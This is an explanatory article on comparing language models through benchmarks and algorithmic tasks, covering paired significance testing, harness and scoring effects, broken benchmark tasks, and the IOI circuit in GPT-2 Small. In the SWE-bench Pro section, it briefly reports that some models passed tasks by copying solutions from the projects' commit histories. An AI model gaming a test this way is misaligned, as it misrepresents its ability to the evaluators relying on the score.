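# Comparing two language models with benchmarks and algorithmic tasks, and explaining the differences from their internals

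## What is compared when two language models are tested, and what would explain a difference?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. People usually compare two such models by giving both the same questions and counting the right answers. The questions may come from a benchmark, which samples broad abilities such as school science or programming, or from a small algorithmic task, which isolates one simple computation. The scores alone don't show what the two networks did differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to find this out by looking for the internal parts that produce an answer in one model and checking what the other model has in their place.

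### From a sentence to a score

A reader would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 Small arrives at the name. GPT-2 Small is a model with about 120 million parameters (learned numbers) that OpenAI released in 2019.

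Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The network then computes a raw score, the logit, for every token on the list. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing the probability of "Mary" by that of "John" cancels the sum in the softmax denominator, so the odds between the two names depend only on the logit difference, $z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. But the right name's average probability was only 49%. Most of the rest must have gone to other tokens, since the sentence can also continue with "the" or "his".

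To produce longer text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest logit.

### Parts, circuits and interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

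$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have written to it. A final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate how much each part added to the logit of "Mary" over that of "John", apart from a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic.

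Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the tokens so far, then copies in a transformed version of their information in proportion to those weights. A head at the final "to" that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can copy that name to the position where the network predicts the next word. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Interpretability researchers often associate them with storing facts and transforming the information that the heads have moved.

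A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that together find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

Ablation, one of two interventions that test such claims, removes a part's contribution to measure what the model loses. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. But later layers may rely on the part's usual level of output, so Wang and colleagues instead substituted its average output over similar sentences with unrelated names.

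In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the sentence above and on a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The researcher then copies one part's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction moves from Mary towards John, that part carries information about who is giving the drink.

### Broad tests and narrow ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such benchmarks each measure the single ability their labels suggest. For each of ten abilities, the researchers generated 2,000 questions, found the MLP weights that mattered most to those questions, set about the top 1% to zero, and reran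 ten benchmarks on the altered model. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on the logic benchmark LogiQA depended most on the weights for temporal reasoning and for commonsense reasoning about causes. The weights for deductive reasoning contributed only modestly. The ability names may be inaccurate, because all ten question sets share a four-choice format and a weight that matters to questions about dates may also matter to other tasks. It is safer to conclude that most benchmarks draw on a mixture of abilities.

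The mixture matters when ranking two models. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba, scores higher than the Llama model on CommonsenseQA (82.7% to 77.1%) but lower on Natural Questions Open (4.7% to 17.9%). People often class both benchmarks as tests of "knowledge", yet the two models rank in opposite orders on them.

An algorithmic task trades breadth for control. Its right answer follows from a known procedure, and a template generates as many examples as the researcher wants. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the practical reasons for choosing IOI: the answer is a single token, so scoring is easy, and the prompts vary along set dimensions such as names, places and word order. A researcher can therefore change one feature and leave the rest alone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, paired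 each IOI prompt with eight altered versions. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, some of the alterations look like this:

| Change | Sentence | Right name |
|---|---|---|
| None | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Order of the first two names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| The giver | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |
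| A third person gives | When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | none |

A model that always output the first name would pass on the original sentence and fail when the order changes. ARC's science questions don't share a template, so their content can't be varied this way, and Mueller and colleagues could alter only their format.

A model may use more than one mechanism even for a narrow task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, within one model, circuits found on one variant of a task often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on another variant. A researcher who pools the variants may therefore find one circuit that blends several.

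Some papers call an algorithmic task a "probe", and the word always has that sense here. Elsewhere in the field, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers its parts output on a given input) to see whether some property, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from them. Such a classifier shows what information is present but doesn't test whether the model can do a task.

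### Which models make a pair

What a researcher can compare inside two models depends on how the models are related.

A base model and its fine-tuned version are the easiest pair to compare. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on further data, so the two models usually have the same arrangement of layers and heads, and each head in the fine-tuned model started as the head at the same place in the base model. The researcher can copy a head's output from one model into the other, or subtract one model's activations from the other's at each position. Barez and colleagues describe methods that learn a dictionary of features from these differences. A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognisable concept. They also warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. Current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

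Small and large models of the same family differ in the number of layers, the number of heads or the width of the residual stream, so a component's position does not identify its counterpart in the other model. Position is also unreliable between two copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting weights. They have the same layout, but the fifth head of a layer in one copy need not correspond to the fifth head of that layer in the other. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) describes matching each head to the head in the other copy with the most similar attention pattern.

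Models can also be compared by the types of attention head they develop. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. In the larger models, these heads appeared earlier in training, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. Size is the natural explanation for these differences, because the models all trained on the same data.

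Models from different families differ in training data, tokenizer and many design details at once. Even giving two models the same input takes care, because a name may be one token in one model and two in another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) restricted its prompts to words that are single tokens in all three models it compared. It then looked in each model for heads with the same attention patterns and ablated them to test whether they affected the answer, since a head can have the expected pattern and contribute nothing.

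In the remaining case, the two models have different architectures, such as a transformer and a recurrent model. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, and a purely recurrent one has no attention heads to match with the transformer's. Researchers can still look for the part of each model that does a given job, such as retrieving a name from earlier in the text. They can also use a crosscoder, which translates the activations of both models into one shared dictionary of features, even when the vectors differ in length. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis until further tests confirm it.

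### Three reasons for a lower score

A capability gap is a difference in how well two models can do a task, rather than in their style or their willingness to do it. A lower score can have at least three causes: the model lacks the computation the task requires, it has the computation but does not use it on this prompt, or the scoring rule fails to detect it.

Scoring takes the least work to check. Under greedy decoding, Mueller and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5 0.5B solved 99% of IOI prompts, while Llama-3.1 8B, with sixteen times the parameters, solved only 71%. When they compared only the probabilities of the two candidate names, both models scored 100%. The 28-point gap came entirely from prompts on which some other word outranked both names, not from a defective IOI circuit in the Llama model.

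Correcting the scoring does not always raise the weaker model above chance. On the easier half of ARC, GPT-2 Small scored 3% under greedy decoding and 23% when only the four answer letters counted, while blind guessing gives 25%. Mueller and colleagues also tested it on questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What colour is a box?", and it scored only 30%. GPT-2 Small apparently cannot handle lettered options at all, so its ARC score is not evidence about whether it knows the science.

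The remaining possibility is that a model has the necessary computation but doesn't use it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, borrow psychology's distinction between performance, how a system does on the test, and competence, what it can compute under ideal conditions. They describe several ways performance can fall short of competence. The test may require an extra skill. It may also allow too little computation. For example, one experimental model, Huginn-0125, got a fill-in-the-blank question wrong after a few internal steps and right after more. Or another mechanism may interfere, as in small transformers trained on modular addition, where memorised answers can still interfere with the output after a general method has formed.

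Extra task demands are especially likely to distort a comparison when one model is much smaller than the other. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares easier and harder ways of testing the same knowledge. To test grammar, for example, one can ask a model which of two sentences is better, or use the easier method of checking which one it assigns the higher probability. The harder formats produced lower scores, and scores fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

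When Mueller and colleagues replaced the ARC answer labels A to D with random letters, accuracy on the easier questions fell from 93% to 86% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 73% to 26% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The gap between the models grew from 20 points to 60, although the science questions were the same. They scored these runs greedily, so some of the drop may again come from stray tokens. Whether this counts as a missing computation depends on what the test is for. The smaller model has trouble connecting an answer to an unfamiliar label, which is a real weakness but not one that people use ARC to measure.

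Millière and Rathkopf argue that looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether such side factors lowered a score. They also caution that researchers can extract a feature or circuit that has little effect on the model's behaviour, so finding one is not enough to show that the model has the competence.

### What an explanation has to deliver

An internal explanation of a capability gap should first name the heads, layers or features that differ between the models and matter to the task. Several heads will usually look plausible, so a control is necessary. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers to see whether the damage was comparable.

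The explanation should also predict the result of an intervention beforehand, so that the result can prove it wrong. If a fine-tuned model does better because certain attention heads now find the right name more reliably, then copying those heads' outputs into the base model should raise its score on that task and have little effect on its scores on unrelated tasks.

Finally, it should state how much of the gap it covers. For an intervention that improves the weaker model, the share of the gap is

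$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

where the $s$ terms are scores on the same test. Suppose two models score 90% and 60%, and a transplant of heads lifts the weaker one to 75%. The transplant accounts for half the gap, and the other half still needs an explanation. This differs from faithfulness, the usual measure for circuits, which is the share of one model's performance that its circuit reproduces alone. Two circuits could each be perfectly faithful and still leave it unclear why one model does better.

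The share of the gap explained can also depend on the direction of the experiment. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that start copying the right name only after the heads that normally do so are ablated. If the stronger model has similar backups, ablating the heads that normally give it its advantage may close little of the gap.

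## When does a difference in benchmark scores show a difference in capability?

An internal explanation of a capability gap is worth looking for only if the gap is real. Suppose model A answers 720 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and model B answers 690. A may be better at this kind of question, or these 1,000 questions may happen to suit it. The gap may also come from the software that ran the test or from faults in the questions. Statistics can account for the chance selection of questions, but the other two causes need separate checks.

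### The error in a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A model's score is then an estimate of how it would do on the whole population, and the standard error describes how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

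$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives about 1.4 points for A and 1.5 for B. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

or about 2.0 points. Dividing the 3.0-point gap by this figure gives a z-score of about 1.5. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, because two equally good models would produce such a gap only 5% of the time. On this calculation A's lead doesn't qualify.

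But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The full results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 590 | 130 | 720 |
| A wrong | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

A paired analysis works with the difference $d$ on each question, which is 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. Writing $b$ for the 130 questions that only A solved and $c$ for the 100 that only B solved, the standard error of the gap becomes

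$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The result is about 1.5 points, so z rises to about 2.0. The same answers now show a barely significant lead for A, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.97 points.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, reaches a similar result from the disagreements alone. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

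$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{30^2}{230} \approx 3.9$$

which is slightly above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The 770 questions on which the models did equally well drop out. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact version that computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. They count only one direction, since they want to know whether a compressed model has become worse than its original. If a lead for either model counts, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 130 to 100 is about 5.6%, which is just on the wrong side of the line.

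Real leaderboards contain pairs this close. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right ending for a passage. The 0.46-point gap had a p-value of 0.049 under the approximate McNemar test and 0.054 under the exact one. Both are weak evidence of a difference, even though only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

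Pairing helps most when the two models are very similar. Kübler and colleagues consider a compressed model that scores about 50%, like its original, and disagrees with it on about 10% of questions. The unpaired formula would overstate the standard error of the difference between their scores by a factor of 2.2. In one of their tests, on a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, pairing showed that a drop of only 0.79 points was very unlikely to be noise.

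### How many questions are enough?

If A's true lead is exactly 3 points, a fresh set of 1,000 questions would produce a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance, Kotawala gives the required number of questions as

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap to detect. With the variance from the example, about 0.229, a 3-point gap needs about 2,000 questions. Miller's own illustration needs only 969 for the same gap, because it assumes half the variance: each question's score is the probability the model gives to the right answer, which varies less than a mark of 0 or 1.

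Kotawala applied this 80% standard to two public leaderboards. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs of models had scores too close to meet the standard with the number of questions used. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models in the top ten also failed to meet it. The standard requires a z-score of 2.8, which is stricter than ordinary significance, so the models in a pair that fails it aren't necessarily equally good.

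All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error of a model's DROP score from 0.44 to 1.34. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the number of unresolved neighbours rose from 4 to 6. Published error bars may often be too narrow for reasons like these. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

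The models add noise of their own, because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A-B]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A-B]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A-B]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

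$A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores on a question, $x$ is the question, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the answers. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise, but Wang found that this was usually the larger part of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of typical models with one answer per problem can detect gaps down to about 11 points. Pairing the results lowers this limit to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

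Miller advises against using greedy decoding as an easier way to remove the randomness. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding turns each of those chances into a certain success or a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling one answer per question gives the same total variance of 1/4, but averaging over repeated samples can remove up to two thirds of it. Averaging doesn't reduce the variance under greedy decoding, because the model gives the same answer each time.

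Agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often use small test sets. Wang mentions Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks. Even a few successes can be informative if the solutions are too hard to guess, and Wang accepts this defence of small sets for something like an important open problem in mathematics, where one success would be enough. Once models solve some tasks and fail others, the usual statistics apply. As a rule of thumb, Wang finds that the standard error of a paired gap is close to that of a single model's score. For a model that solves half of 100 tasks, this is 5 points, so a lead below about 10 points could easily be luck.

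### Looking for the gap in many places

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. A researcher who wants to know where A beats B might test each subject separately at the 5% level. If the models were equally good at all of them, about three subjects would still show a significant difference, since 57 × 0.05 = 2.85. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 95% if the subjects were independent. The researcher could then try to explain why A is better at virology, for example, when the difference in scores was due to chance.

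The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each subject then has to pass a threshold of about 0.09%, or a z-score of about 3.3. This requires a much larger gap, about 16 points instead of 9 in a subject with 100 questions and the same 23% rate of disagreement as in the example. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Another option is to pick promising subjects using half the questions and test them on the other half. This also gives a fairer estimate of the gap's size, because a gap selected for being large will usually shrink on new questions.

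The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a table of ten models and 57 subjects allows 2,565 comparisons. Software that searches for differences can make even more.

### One model, two scores

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that presents the tasks and controls which parts of its earlier work the model can still see. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and goals. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

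In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, so a fair comparison has to go row by row:

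| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's score of 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, and at maximum effort the harness alone makes a difference of 36 points. When both models use the Standard harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the gap is 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been capable of more than its score suggests. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solves all six levels of one game with retained reasoning and compaction, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

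ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies. That is sensible for a ranking, but identical conditions may still suit one model better than another. A model that normally relies on its retained reasoning must work without it in this harness. Similarly, Hu and Frank's smaller models lost more points when a test's format made extra demands. Some of the 55 points may therefore reflect how well each model takes notes rather than how well it works out the rules of a game. Running both models in both harnesses would help separate these abilities.

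The method of extracting answers from a model's text can change its benchmark score. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts the final answer on GSM8K, and the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with exactly the same output. This was one model on one task, but the change is far larger than most gaps people use to rank models.

### Faulty questions

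SWE-bench Pro uses hidden tests to check whether a model can make a requested change to a real software project. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

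An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, labelled 249 of the flagged tasks broken (34.1%). Some hidden tests require details that the prompt doesn't mention, so they reject correct solutions. Others check too little and pass incomplete ones. The auditors also found prompts that omit requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Since people reviewed only the flagged tasks, the count may miss some faults. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the two estimates are compatible.

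Broken tasks that no model can pass shrink the gap between two models' scores. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a 10-point lead on the sound tasks becomes a 7-point lead overall. But results on SWE-bench Pro suggest that models can pass many broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model therefore passed 587 tasks. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed must have been broken. It passed some of these because their tests check too little, but by the same count that fault affects only about 30 tasks. In other cases, the model must have met requirements that the prompt left out or misstated.

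A model could pass a faulty task by guessing well, by having seen the project's code in training, or by looking up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If two models differ in how often they pass faulty tasks in these ways, the resulting gap in their scores has little to do with programming skill. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the gap look more certain, because it would shrink the standard error, which doesn't account for faulty tasks.

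### Equal scores, different answers

If the 230 disagreements between A and B had split evenly, 115 each way, the models would have tied despite differing on almost a quarter of the questions. A compressed model and its original often come close to such a tie. Compression usually means quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models could keep nearly the same accuracy as their originals while many answers changed from right to wrong and about as many changed from wrong to right.

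Singh looked for the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh points out that such an exact balance is more likely to happen by chance on a small set of questions.

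Kübler and colleagues object that many flips also occur when nobody has compressed the model, so a flip is not necessarily a sign of damage. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which requests the machine processes together. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny numerical change can swap them. A flip count therefore needs a control, such as running the original model twice under different conditions. But Dutta and colleagues also compared the models on MT-Bench, a test of free-form writing and conversation, and the compressed ones did significantly worse. So at least some of the changes that left accuracy equal were real losses.

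A tie is also weaker evidence than it looks. A test that finds no significant difference may simply have too few questions. To show that two models are equally good, a researcher has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible and then show that the true gap lies within that margin. For two models that are in fact equally good, Singh gives the number of questions this takes, again with an 80% chance of success, as

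$$n = \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2 \, p_d}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ the share of questions on which the models disagree. Singh applied two methods of quantization, GPTQ and AWQ, to Qwen2.5-7B and tested both versions on 1,000 GSM8K questions. They scored 74.3% and 73.7% but disagreed on 17.7% of the questions, so a margin of 2 points would require 2,730. The small lead wasn't stable either. Quantization methods use a sample of text to choose their settings, and across eight pairings of models and benchmarks, a different sample was enough to reverse the order of the two methods in five.

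### From questions to skills

The individual results can also suggest which skills separate two models. A researcher can sort the 130 questions that only A solved and the 100 that only B solved by topic, length or number of steps. If most of A's extra successes involve several steps of arithmetic and B's don't, A may be better at multi-step arithmetic. With one answer per question, though, many of the 230 disagreements may be luck, and Wang warns that a small number of questions gives no reliable signal when prediction noise is high. Repeating each question several times helps to separate consistent differences from chance.

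Factor analysis looks for such patterns across many models and tasks at once. It assumes that a few hidden abilities account for most of the variation in scores:

$$s_{mj} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{mk} + e_{mj}$$

Here $s_{mj}$ is the standardised score of model $m$ on task $j$, $f_{mk}$ is the model's level on factor $k$, $\lambda_{jk}$ (the loading) is how strongly the task depends on that factor, and $e_{mj}$ is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting ordinary text) and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance.

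Larger models scored higher on all three factors, most clearly on comprehension. Models that had been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned to follow requests) tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modelling. If A was instruction-tuned and B wasn't, it would make sense to look first at tasks that load on reasoning.

The evidence for the three abilities is limited. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where statisticians usually look for at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis grouped most of the tasks in a similar way, but it used the same 29 models, 17 of which came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The names of the abilities are also interpretations. BBQ, a test of social bias, had one of the highest loadings on "reasoning", while a test of deduction about short stories loaded only weakly on it. The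 models are now several generations old, and newer ones may differ from each other in other ways.

A factor describes which scores rise and fall together across models, and this can happen without any shared mechanism inside them. This is the main limitation, and a larger or more recent set of models would not remove it. Developers who train on more mathematics may also train on more code, so scores in both would rise together even if the networks used separate parts for each. A shared format can have the same effect, because a model that is poor at retrieving the right option's letter from the prompt will lose points in every MMLU subject.

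Kim and colleagues' ablations come closer to identifying a mechanism because they alter the weights of a single model. A researcher can use a higher "reasoning" factor to choose which tasks to examine next. On GSM8K, for example, A's advantage could come from attention heads that copy intermediate results more reliably or from MLP layers that add more accurately, and either would raise the same factor.

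## What does indirect object identification measure, and how should two models be scored on it?

IOI scores should be easier to interpret than GSM8K scores, because each IOI prompt has one right answer and a known procedure for finding it. But the published results for GPT-2 Small conflict. One paper reports that the model almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one, and another that it does little better than chance. The papers used different prompts and scoring rules, and may not have tested the same model.

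### How the prompts are built

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. In every sentence, one person (the subject) gives or says something to another (the indirect object). The subject's name appears twice, and the prompt stops just before the indirect object's name would appear again.

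Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B the subject, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, counting the missing "Mary" at the end. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. A model that always repeats the first name scores 50% on an even mixture of the two orders.

Each name is a single token, so a template's words stay at the same positions whichever names fill it. Researchers rely on this alignment when they average a head's output over many sentences.

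Wang and colleagues took these averages for ablations from a corrupted set called ABC, in which three unrelated names fill the same templates. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept some useful information, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The procedure is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. In the ABBA sentence about Mary and John, the circuit in GPT-2 Small works roughly as follows:

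1. At "went", two previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads attend to "went", which they find through the record from step 1. Both groups signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and pick up this signal. They use it to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
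4. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the names. Because of step 3 they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.
5. Two negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

The remaining eight of the 26 heads are the backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over much of the copying and the negative heads lowered the logit difference by less than before.

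When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head usually attends to the earlier B and predicts that B will come next. In the IOI sentence, it would predict "went" after the second "John". The IOI circuit instead uses the attention to "went" to locate the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by copying in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was approximately

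$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The token signal $t$ takes the same values, or 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. With a correct token signal but a reversed position signal, the measured difference was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". GPT-2 Small therefore solves the task mostly by avoiding a position. A model that relied entirely on the word itself could do just as well on ordinary IOI prompts, so equal scores don't show that two models use the same signals.

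When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their ABC averages, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. This test left the MLP layers intact. The model cannot do the task if all MLP layers after the first are removed, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' contribution.

### Does the algorithm cover the behaviour?

A model could get every ordinary IOI prompt right with the simpler rule of outputting the name that was *not* mentioned last. The subject's second mention always comes last in these prompts, so the model wouldn't need to check whether a name has occurred twice. A perfect IOI score therefore can't show whether a model uses this rule or detects the repeated name.

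Prompts that repeat both names can separate them. An example is "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The three-step algorithm would discard both names and have nothing left to output, while the simpler rule still gives "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on prompts of this kind, with a control that mentioned the subject a third time instead:

| Prompts | Logit difference | Right name preferred |
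|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 99.3% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 99.6% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 76.6% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone is harmless. Repeating the right name made the model prefer the wrong one on almost a quarter of the prompts, which is good evidence that GPT-2 Small uses repetition to decide between the names. But a model that used only repetition should have fallen to about 50%. The 27 points above that must come from something the three-step description leaves out, perhaps the order or recency of the names. Wang and colleagues note that in these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the indirect object, a behavior their circuit analysis didn't cover.

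The circuit also suggests a harder test. Its duplicate-token heads respond to repeated tokens even in random sequences, so they probably detect repeated words rather than repeated people. If so, mentioning a shop on "Mary Street" should lower the logit difference too. A model that keeps track of people should be less affected, so two models with the same ordinary IOI score could differ widely on such prompts.

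### Three scores

Researchers score IOI in three main ways. One is the logit difference, averaged over all $N$ prompts. Another is the preference rate, the share of prompts on which the right name's logit, $z_{\text{IO}}$, is higher than that of the subject's name, $z_{\text{S}}$:

$$\text{Pref} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[z_{\text{IO}}^{(i)} > z_{\text{S}}^{(i)}\right]$$

Top-1 accuracy is the share on which the right name outranks every other token in the vocabulary:

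$$\text{Top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{IO} = \arg\max_{v} z_{v}^{(i)}\right]$$

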